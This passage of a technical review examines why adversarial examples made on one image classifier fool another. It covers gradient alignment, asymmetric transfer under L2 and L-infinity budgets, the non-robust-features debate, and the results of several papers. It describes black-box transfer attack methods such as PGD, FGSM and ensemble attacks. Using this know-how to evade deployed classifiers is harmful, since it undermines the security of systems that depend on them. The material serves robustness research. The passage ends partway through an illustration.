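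Swapping A and B gives the attack in the other direction. The alignment stays the same, but the harm now depends on the size of A's gradient instead of B's. The size of the source's gradient has no effect because the attack uses only its direction. When the alignment is positive, the harm from A to B is therefore ‖g_B‖ / ‖g_A‖ times the harm from B to A. If B has the larger gradients, A will look like the better source, but only because B's loss rises more steeply.

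A direct attack on B raises its loss by ε · ‖g_B‖₂. Dividing the loss increase from a transferred attack by this amount leaves cos θ, so under L2 the relative transfer should be equal in both directions. In the earlier split of a transfer table, gradient size corresponds to the target's weakness and alignment to a symmetrical pair effect, except that here the two multiply instead of adding. The formula has no term for the source's own strength.

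A rise in loss doesn't always change a model's answer. Whether it does depends on the margin, so it helps to use the gradient of the margin. For a two-class model, this lies along the same line as the gradient of the loss. The attack on A fools B if ε · ‖g_B‖₂ · cos θ is larger than B's margin. For example, suppose the budget ε is 0.5, the margin gradients have size 1 for A and 4 for B, the alignment cos θ is 0.4, and both models have a margin of 0.45.

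| Attack made on | Tried on | Fall in margin | Fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Yes |
| B | B | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | Yes |
| A | B | 0.5 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.8 | Yes |
| B | A | 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 | No |

Both direct attacks succeed, but only the adversarial example made on A transfers to the other model. Dividing the margin by the gradient size gives the approximate distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. This is 0.45 for A and about 0.11 for B. An attack of length 0.5 on either model moves the image 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 towards the other model's boundary, which is far enough to cross B's but not A's. If B's margin were 1.8, its boundary would also be 0.45 away, and neither example would transfer even though B's gradient is four times as large. The asymmetry therefore depends on both margin and gradient size.

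By the same reasoning, an alignment that looks small can be enough for transfer. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value, so random noise does little harm. An alignment of 0.05 is nearly 20 times that, and it is enough for transfer if the target's boundary lies within a twentieth of the budget.

### Asymmetry from the L-infinity norm

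The symmetry of relative transfer holds for L2, but transfer studies mostly use L-infinity budgets. In that case the first-order attack is FGSM, and the relative transfer from A to B becomes

sign(g_A) · g_B / ‖g_B‖₁

where ‖g_B‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of B's gradient. Swapping A and B now changes the result. Suppose an image has four inputs, A's gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B's is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both gradients have an L2 length of 1, and their alignment is 0.5.

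| Direction | Relative transfer, L2 | Relative transfer, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B to A | 0.5 | 1 |

The L-infinity attack on B moves all four inputs by the full ε, including the only one that affects A, so it harms A as much as a direct attack would. The attack on A moves only that one input and leaves the other three that affect B unchanged. Real gradients rarely contain exact zeros, and the sign function turns even a tiny entry into a full-sized step. But if the signs of A's tiny entries are unrelated to the signs of B's corresponding entries, the effects of those steps on B cancel on average, and the expected relative transfer is still 0.25.

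A model whose gradient is spread evenly over the image is therefore a good L-infinity source for a model whose gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, while the reverse attack is relatively less effective. This asymmetry in relative transfer under L-infinity is consistent with the gradient explanation, but it can't be detected from the ordinary cosine between the two gradients.

### Neighbouring boundaries and shared directions

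If the explanation is right, the two models' decision boundaries should lie close together where transferable examples cross them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this distance for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, and again on DREBIN, a collection of Android applications labelled as malicious or harmless. From each test input they moved in three directions: towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random point that the first model put in another class. Along each direction, they measured the distance to the first model's boundary and the distance between the two models' boundaries.

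For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the input in all three directions. For two fully connected networks, the source's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were an average of 0.32 apart. An attack of length 5 would easily cross both. The support vector machine was an exception when used as the source, because the boundaries were much farther apart in its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to their software, which splits the ten-digit problem into separate one-against-the-rest problems.

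They also estimated how many independent directions an attacker can use. Suppose that fooling a model requires raising its loss by γ. A direction of length ε does this, to first order, if the gradient's component along it is at least γ/ε. The squares of the gradient's components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than ‖g‖². The largest possible number of perpendicular directions that all work is therefore

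k = (ε · ‖g‖₂ / γ)², rounded down

up to the number of inputs. The number grows with the square of the gradient size. In the illustration above, with the margin in place of γ, B has 19 such directions and A has just one.

For two fully connected networks on MNIST, with perturbations limited to length 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random perturbations of length 5 in the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of 15.18 directions that fooled the source, of which 2.24 transferred, but random perturbations in that space fooled the target 63% of the time.

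So in these experiments, transferable examples were not isolated points that fooled both models by chance. However, the attacks took a single step along the gradient, the setting that best suits a first-order theory. PGD can follow details of the source model that a single step misses.

### Gradient size, alignment and loss variance

Demontis and colleagues turned the theory into three measures that need no simulated attack on the target. For an input x with label y they are

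S = ‖g_B‖, the size of the target's input gradient

R = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖₂ · ‖g_B‖₂), the gradient alignment

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])², the variance of the source's loss ℓ

S uses the norm that matches the budget, so it is the L2 length for an L2 attack and the sum of absolute entries for an L-infinity attack. In V, the averages E run over source models of the same kind trained on different samples of data. The first-order formula contains S and R but not V. V is added because an attacker who climbs a very irregular loss may stop at a peak that exists only because of the source's particular training sample.

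In the main experiment, classifiers learned to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. Each target trained on 5,900 digits and each source on a separate 5,900. The attacks altered 1,000 test digits, with L2 limits of up to 5 on the size of the change. They used a projected gradient method with a search for the step size at each step. The researchers tested six kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, logistic regression and neural networks, each with strong regularisation and with weak or no regularisation. Regularisation discourages complexity in training, for example by keeping the weights small. The researchers averaged the results over ten repetitions.

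For every kind of classifier open to gradient attacks, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Pairs with higher alignment had a higher ratio of transferred error to white-box error, a statistically significant correlation. Classifiers whose loss varied more between training samples were worse sources. The strongly regularised versions were better sources on average, even when trained on a fifth of the source data. The DREBIN experiments, in which the attacker could only add features to malicious applications, confirmed the main findings.

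Regularisation should therefore make transfer asymmetric, because a smoother model has smaller gradients, which make it a harder target, and a more stable loss, which makes it a better source. Examples should transfer well from smooth models to rough ones and poorly in reverse. The linear classifiers in Szegedy and colleagues' first transfer table showed this pattern, although that comparison used different perturbation budgets in the two directions.

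Demontis and colleagues compare gradient sizes only between classifiers that learn in the same way, because a larger gradient did not mean a more vulnerable model across different kinds of classifier. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients in the experiment but was not the easiest to attack. The explanation is therefore of limited use for gaps between, for example, a transformer and a convolutional network.

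Later work on ImageNet confirmed that the source's smoothness matters. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a trained source for one epoch to match another model's predictions. PGD examples made on the fine-tuned source transferred better, and its input gradients were smaller. On clean images, their average length fell from 0.056 to 0.032 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.060 to 0.029 for a vision transformer. On images already attacked with PGD, it fell from 0.453 to 0.171 for the ResNet.

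In the first-order formula, the size of the source's gradient has no effect on transfer, so smaller gradients can't be the direct reason for the improvement. Ma and colleagues attribute it to a smoother loss, on which PGD stops at broad peaks that other models are more likely to share. Matching another model's predictions may also have made the gradients better aligned. The formula does include alignment, but better alignment should help transfer in both directions.

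### An experiment on gradient size

Most evidence for the explanation is correlational, because models that differ in gradient size also differ in other ways. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, changed the gradient size deliberately. They trained pairs of LeNets, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Both models in a pair started from the same random weights, but a regularization term pushed each towards a chosen gradient size. They measured the gradient of the correct class's probability, not of the loss or the margin. One model's gradient size was always 0.1, and the other's ranged from 0.5 to 7.0 across pairs.

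The attack was I-FGSM, the repeated gradient-sign attack, with an L-infinity budget of 1.0. Each row of the table gives transfer rates averaged over ten pairs, from attacks on 1,000 test images.

| Gradient size of the steeper model | Smooth model (0.1) to steeper model | Steeper model to smooth model (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| 1.0 | 0.834 | 0.560 |
| 3.0 | 0.783 | 0.278 |
| 5.0 | 0.757 | 0.176 |
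| 7.0 | 0.768 | 0.143 |

At gradient sizes 0.1 and 7.0, examples transferred to the steeper model 76.8% of the time and to the other model 14.3% of the time, an asymmetry in the predicted direction. The two models had the same architecture, training images and initial weights, so none of these explains the gap. This is the best single piece of evidence that gradient size, or something that changes with it, can cause asymmetric transfer.

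The growth of the gap fits the formula less well. Transfer to the steeper model should rise as its gradient grows from 0.5 to 7.0, but it stayed roughly level, falling slightly. In the other direction, the target was always the smooth model, whose gradient size never changed, so the predicted harm is constant if the alignment is constant. Instead, success fell from 82.3% to 14.3% as the *source's* gradient grew. The first row also fits poorly, because a fivefold difference in gradient size produced no asymmetry.

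The formula would fit most of the table if the two models' gradients pointed in increasingly different directions as their sizes moved apart. Harm to the smooth model would then fall with the alignment. Harm to the steeper model could stay about level, because its growing gradient could offset the lower alignment. Adam and colleagues left alignment out of this analysis on the grounds that it is the same in both directions, so this possibility remains untested. Alternatively, the steeper models may have been poor sources because their losses were more irregular, as the variance measure of Demontis and colleagues would suggest.

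The perturbation budget of 1.0 is another difficulty. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, this budget lets every pixel go from black to white. Adam and colleagues call it "unconventionally large" and chose it so that most attacks would succeed against the model used to generate them. A first-order formula describes small changes, so the measured gradient may not predict the effect of a change this large.

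### Why gradient size can mislead

Gradient size depends on which output one differentiates and on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 5 makes its margins and margin gradients five times as large, but does not change its predictions, its decision boundaries or the distances to them. Ignoring rounding errors, an L2 attack on a two-class model also takes the same steps, because it divides the gradient by its length. The model is therefore no easier to fool, and its adversarial examples transfer as they did before.

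Multiplying a model's scores by a constant greater than 1 can make the margin gradient larger and the probability gradient smaller without changing the model's robustness. In a two-class model that gives the right class a probability p, the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. At a margin of 2, p is 0.88 and the factor p(1 − p) is 0.105. Multiplying the scores by 5 raises the margin to 10 and p to 0.99995, and lowers the factor to 0.000045. The margin gradient is then five times as large, but the probability gradient is more than 400 times smaller.

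Adam and colleagues controlled the probability gradient, so some of their smooth models may have had small gradients because they were very confident, not because their boundaries were far from the inputs. Confidence alone could not produce the asymmetry, since rescaling a model's logits doesn't move its boundaries, so the training must also have changed the shape of the models. We can't tell how much from the table, because it doesn't give each model's margin or distance to the boundary. Comparing the margin divided by the size of its gradient would avoid this problem, because rescaling leaves that ratio unchanged.

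### Models with opposed gradients

Adam and colleagues also varied gradient alignment in pairs of LeNets on MNIST. They kept the gradient sizes similar within each pair and trained the gradients to be parallel, perpendicular or opposed at the training images. They tested twenty pairs in each group with the same gradient-sign attack and with Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a small change that makes the source model confidently wrong.

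| Training | Gradient-sign attack, the two directions | Carlini–Wagner attack, the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| No control of alignment | 0.268 and 0.311 | 0.044 and 0.048 |
| Parallel | 0.720 and 0.741 | 0.696 and 0.687 |
| Perpendicular | 0.117 and 0.133 | 0.023 and 0.022 |
| Opposed | 0.435 and 0.487 | 0.456 and 0.493 |

The first three rows support the explanation. Model pairs that weren't altered had a mean alignment of about 0.21. Moving the alignment towards 1 increased transfer, and moving it towards 0 reduced it, as expected. When the two models had similar gradient sizes, transfer rates in the two directions also stayed close. Because the researchers changed the alignment themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

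The last row contradicts the formula. The opposed pairs had a mean alignment of −0.892, so an attack on one model should have made the other more confident of the right answer. Yet gradient-sign examples transferred between them 44% to 49% of the time, more often than between untouched pairs. Carlini–Wagner examples transferred about ten times as often between opposed pairs as between untouched ones.

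Adam and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the gradients were not perfectly opposed, and the attack may first have raised the target model's confidence, then carried the image over a peak into a region of low confidence. The first is weak, since at −0.892 the formula still predicts that the attack helps the target. The second is more plausible, and means that the gradient at the clean image did not determine where the attack ended up. The large budget may have contributed to the gradient-sign result, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed budget and produced nearly the same rates.

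Results from models trained to have opposed gradients may also generalize poorly to models trained without that objective. If one network learns to treat a certain change as evidence for a digit and the other as evidence against it, both depend heavily on the same patterns in the image. Perpendicular gradients could mean that the networks use different patterns, which would explain why that group had the lowest transfer.

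### Recent tests of alignment

A model's gradient at a clean image is a better guide to its gradients at nearby points for some models than for others. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures this as the average cosine between a model's gradient at an image and its gradients at slightly altered copies. The average is 0.98 to 1.00 for adversarially trained models, 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A cosine of 0.64 means that a slight change to an ImageNet photograph turns the ordinary network's gradient by about 50 degrees. PGD makes many such changes, and the two models' gradients can become more or less aligned as it does.

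This instability also makes alignment look lower than it is. Suppose two networks each have a stable gradient direction plus local fluctuations that are unrelated between the networks, and each has a self-consistency of 0.64. If the stable parts have a cosine of 0.5, the measured alignment will be about 0.32. An attack that averages out the fluctuations over many steps could then transfer better than one would expect from the clean gradients.

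*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent support. It compares four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones, using a simplified gradient that records only whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss, lower it or barely change it. The cosine between two models' simplified gradients was close to zero if either model was ordinary, and consistently positive if both were robust. Relative transfer under PGD with a budget of 4/255 followed the same pattern, even between robust models with different architectures. Since the main contrast is between two groups of models, the result doesn't show that the cosine can rank pairs within a group.

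A symmetric measure also can't explain why transfer differs by direction. PGD examples transferred from a robust ResNet-50 to an ordinary one 5.6% of the time, and in the other direction 0.4% of the time. Dividing each rate by the white-box success rate on the target model (100% and 32.2%) gives relative transfer of 0.056 and 0.012. The gradient explanation allows for this asymmetry, because robust models tend to have smaller gradients and because relative transfer can be asymmetric under L-infinity. But the 0.4% rate is only two of 500 images, so the size of the remaining gap is very uncertain.

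Two smaller tests found little or no link between alignment and transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system, whose connections follow a map of real neurons, with six convolutional networks. At a fixed budget, examples transferred between the fly models 61% of the time, with a mean alignment of 0.14. Examples transferred between convolutional networks of the same size 50% of the time, even though their mean alignment was −0.08. This is weak evidence against the formula, because an average near zero can include pairs with positive alignment, and the 50% rate comes from only 24 outcomes across six ordered pairs. When the researchers scaled the budget to each source, the ranking reversed, with rates of 15% for the fly models and 29% for the convolutional networks.

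*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) found that gradient alignment did not predict the damage from transferred attacks on detectors of cyberattacks (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). That p-value suggests a sample of about six, too small to rule out a strong relationship. In the same paper, PGD examples made on a small neural network initially did 4.6 times as much damage to a simulated quantum classifier as examples made on the classifier did to the network. But the network lacked a setting that corrects for unequal class sizes, and it scored below random guessing. Adding the setting reduced the ratio to 0.9, so a large asymmetry may reflect a flaw in how one model was set up.

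Neither architecture had changed, so the original asymmetry came from one badly trained model. Retraining changes a model's gradients, its margins and how much accuracy it has to lose, and the ratio alone can't separate these causes. The effect did not recur on a gas-pipeline dataset or two simulated power grids, where correcting the setting changed the ratio by at most 12%.

### What makes gradients align

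The formula doesn't explain why separately trained models should have aligned gradients. Part of the reason may be the data. Tramèr and colleagues moved test images of 3s and 7s towards the wrong class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This attack uses no model's gradient. A change of L2 length 4 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The digits remained easy for people to read. All these models had learned to rely on the same difference between the classes, which would give their gradients a common component.

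Tramèr and colleagues then changed the data so that this was no longer true. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier, whose adversarial examples transferred to each other more than 60% of the time. They altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative by itself. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart. After training on the new images, both classifiers were still easy to fool with small changes, but the linear one was vulnerable to the usual attack and the quadratic one to a change in the two central pixels. Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required combining the two changes.

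## The view that models share predictive but fragile patterns in the data

The altered 3s and 7s show that the training data can decide whether an attack transfers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this idea and argues that natural images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. Separately trained models therefore learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that reverses them for one model also reverses them for the others.

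### Useful features and fragile ones

For a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Two averages over the data describe it:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value that y · f(x + δ) can take for any allowed change δ

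A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean inputs (positive usefulness), but an attacker can make it predict the opposite (negative robust usefulness).

Suppose the data has two independent, normally distributed inputs. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.2.

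| Input | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.57 | 84% |
| Second | 0.89 | −0.89 | 98% |

The most accurate linear classifier gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40. It classifies 98.7% of clean inputs correctly but only about 8% of attacked ones. A second classifier trained on fresh data would learn nearly the same weights, so the same attack would fool it too. The two classifiers' gradients would also be closely aligned, as the gradient view requires.

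### Training on attacked, relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether PGD really changes patterns of this kind. On CIFAR-10 the experiment had four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image and run targeted PGD towards it, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 steps of 0.1.
3. Label the attacked image with the wrong class. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary photograph with a mistaken label.
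4. Train a new model on these images alone, then test it on clean images with their true labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labeled every cat "deer". They repeated both versions on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, with a perturbation budget of 3.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Reduced ImageNet accuracy |
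|---|---|---|
| Clean images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the stricter test because a model that learned from the visible content would label clean images of cats as deer, so the trained model's accuracy on true labels must come from what the attack added. The CIFAR-10 model gave clean images their true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2%. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the attacked images with an adversarially trained model, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. A model trained on those images chose the true class only 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%.

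The random version is weaker evidence because its visible content starts out unrelated to the label, so even a slight push towards the new class makes that content informative. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point and replied that the next-class version controls for it. In that version, the robust features are already correlated with the wrong label, and a small change cannot reverse that correlation.

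Eric Wallace raised a different objection in the same discussion, that the new model might be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two models have different architectures, so the new model can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must predict the labels of clean images, or the new model would do badly on those images. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how a network represents those features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the same result to attacks that activate interfering combinations of useful circuits.

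### From learning to transfer

If shared patterns cause transfer, an architecture that readily learns the source's patterns should also be easy to fool with the source's examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50 and recorded their accuracy on clean images. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary models of the same five architectures. The examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the next-class images. The same was true of targeted attacks.

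This links transfer to learning, but the test covered only five architectures and used raw transfer success rates, which don't account for some targets being easier to fool. The test also used only one source model, so it couldn't measure asymmetry.

### Examples that exploit one model's quirks

Changing the examples while keeping the architecture fixed gives a more controlled test. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did this as an objection to Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source and ten more from fresh random weights. The modified PGD attack lowers the sum of two losses:

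loss of the source for the chosen wrong class + average loss of the other ten for the right class

The attack therefore looks for changes that fool the source model while the other ten models still classify the image correctly. Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, then used them to repeat the next-class experiment. The first two numeric columns show how often each model predicted the attacker's target class.

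| Attack | Source fooled | New model fooled | Accuracy after training on the examples: true class | Accuracy after training on the examples: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, modified | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, modified | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Adversarial examples that work on only one model therefore exist within the same budget, even though ordinary PGD tends to find ones that transfer. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful features. They added that the new examples lost both their transfer and their usefulness as training data, which matches the trend line from the five architectures.

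Both sides are right about this experiment. It favours the feature view of transfer but doesn't fully isolate the cause, because penalising whatever fools ten other ResNet-18s removes both shared patterns in the data and any weakness that comes from the ResNet-18 design. Models also don't always prefer fragile patterns to visible ones. In the L-infinity PGD row, the new model learned the next-class labels better than the true ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found with their smaller L2 budget.

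Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the fragility could not come from the data. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, its predictions changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust model.

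Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For example, one could add to the feature "has pointed ears" a term that detects a pixel pattern never found in natural images. The sum predicts cats as well as the ears do, but an attacker can reverse it by changing pixels. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows such features, but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on such a feature would change only the meaningless pixels, so a model trained on the altered images would learn nothing that helped it classify clean ones.

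### How common the quirks are

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often ordinary PGD relies on one model's quirks. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the outputs of four copies trained from different random weights. Their score is the change in this average output between the clean and the attacked image, divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affected the copies, and a score of 1 means they respond as if the image had changed class.

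The table shows the share of successful examples from targeted L-infinity PGD with 100 steps that scored below 0.1. The last column is for models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

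Quirks matter mostly at small budgets. Once the budget is large enough to change the shared patterns, PGD almost always changes them. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the quirks, but changing the shared patterns still required an average L2 change of 0.38, the same as without it. These results fit the earlier finding by Demontis and colleagues that models with irregular losses are poor sources.

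The score defines a shared pattern by its effect on other models, so it can't by itself prove that shared patterns cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues therefore ran two separate checks. They repeated Nakkiran's training experiment, and accuracy on true labels fell from 33.4% with ordinary PGD examples to 7.8% with the modified, non-transferable ones. They also applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while the modified ones kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the original label. However, all the copies were ResNet-50s, so a weakness common to that architecture would still count as a pattern in the data.

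### When models learn from the same images in different ways

If the data alone determined which patterns a model learns, changing the training method would make little difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a model to match two altered copies of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

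Li and colleagues made training images that carried only the non-robust features of a model trained with labels, then trained new models on them with each method. They fitted a linear classifier to each new model's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.433 for contrastive learning and 0.307 for the method with the lowest ratio. With images that carried only robust features, the lowest ratio was 0.791. From the results of Ilyas and colleagues, who trained only with labels, they calculate a ratio of 0.823 for non-robust features.

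Adversarial examples showed the same divide. They transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 all trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images and a classifier learns to associate with a class.

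Whether such shortcuts should be called "features" depends partly on the definition. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, counts them as genuine features because they help predict the labels of new natural images. The feature view explains the transfer results here well, since models that learn different patterns should not be vulnerable to the same attacks. But the results also show that models trained on the same data do not necessarily learn the same patterns, because the training objective matters too. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that the data may not be the only cause.

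In other cases, very different models share weaknesses. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made on neural networks transfer to classifiers that use hand-designed summaries of the edges in an image. These classifiers learn from labels which features to rely on, but they don't learn the features themselves.

Li and colleagues also disputed a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had built a "robust" training set by keeping only the features that an adversarially trained model uses. A model trained normally on this set kept 48.2% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a model trained on the original images. When Li and colleagues built such a set and attacked the resulting model with AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, it kept only 12.37% accuracy. They took this as a sign that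 some fragility does not come from the data. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that the "robust" images still contained fragile features. At 8/255, fewer than a tenth of successful attacks on their own version of such a model scored below 0.1, so most of them changed shared patterns.

### Why two models make different mistakes

Shared patterns explain why two models might both classify an attacked image of a cat as a dog, but they don't obviously explain why one might classify it as a dog and the other as a frog. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) separated these two outcomes, using images that both models classified correctly before the attack. Most successful transfers produced the same mistake on both models. But different mistakes occurred even between networks with the same architecture and initial weights, and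 allowing larger perturbations did not make them rarer.

Their explanation is that one attacked image can contain fragile patterns of several classes. If the attack adds both dog and frog patterns to an image of a cat, a model that relies more on the dog patterns will classify it as a dog, and one that relies more on the frog patterns will classify it as a frog. To test this, they used a version of PGD that pushed two models towards two different wrong classes at once. On CIFAR-10, more than 90% of the images made both models predict their intended wrong classes. They then trained new models on these images, labelled with either the first model's wrong class or the second's.

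When both attacked models were ResNet-18s, new models trained on the altered images with either set of labels reached 50% to 59% accuracy on clean images. The same images therefore contained useful patterns of two wrong classes.

This also explains why targeted attacks transfer less often. An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the patterns it adds outweighs the right class in the target model, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the target model gives the most weight to the patterns of the chosen class. Liu and colleagues had found that attacking several models together helps, and doing so favours patterns that all of them associate with that class. Waseda and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images. Targeted examples made on a ResNet-18 led a VGG-16 to the chosen class 426 times. When they attacked a DenseNet-121 at the same time, this rose to 842, even though the number of images that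 failed to fool the ResNet-18 itself rose from 414 to 1,988. The joint attack relied less on patterns that only the ResNet-18 used and more on widely shared ones.

### A theory for data near a curved surface

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive transfer mathematically from the assumption that natural images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In their two-class model, the sign of a score f(x) gives the answer, and the score is a product of two factors:

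f(x) = s(x) · c(x)

s(x) = (d_B − d_A) / (d_B + d_A)

c(x) = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here d_A and d_B are the distances from x to the regions the model has learned for classes A and B, and d is the distance from x to the surface. The first factor is positive when the input is closer to A. The second is 1 on the surface, 0 at distance r and negative beyond r. With r = 0.2, an image of class A moved 0.3 off the surface has c = −0.2, so the model classifies it as B although it is still closer to A.

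Chen and Liu prove that any adversarial example for the source also fools the target if the two classes are well separated compared with the budget, both models have the same second factor, and the original image lies in one of the regions the source has learned. This holds even if the source misclassifies the original image, which would explain why inaccurate substitute models can produce transferable examples. They also prove that if r is small enough relative to the folds of the surface, every image has an adversarial example off the surface. Where the surface folds more tightly, moving away from one part can bring the image close to another, so some images may have no such example. Chen and Liu suggest that this is one reason transfer rates are hard to raise.

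The first theorem depends heavily on giving both models the same second factor, which is close to assuming that they share a weakness. The result is also weaker for the neural networks that Chen and Liu use to approximate these classifiers, where they prove only that the example sharply lowers the target's confidence, not that it changes the answer. The theory also doesn't explain the relabelling experiment. Clean images of both classes lie at distance 0 from the surface, so that distance does not predict the label and is not a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

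The theory allows asymmetry if the two models have different values of r. Suppose r is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and an attack on either model moves an image 0.25 straight off a flat surface. The image fools A, the weaker target, but not B, whichever model the attacker used.

### Direction when one model relies on more patterns

Under the feature view, transfer can also be asymmetric when two models rely on different numbers of patterns. In the following illustration, model A uses patterns 1 and 2, and model B uses patterns 1 to 5. Each pattern a model uses adds 1 to its score for the right class when intact and subtracts 1 when an attack has reversed it. A negative score means an error.

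| Attack | Patterns reversed | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 1 and 2 | −2 | 1 |
| On B, reversing every pattern it uses | 1 to 5 | −2 | −5 |
| On B, stopping as soon as it errs | 3, 4 and 5 | 2 | −1 |

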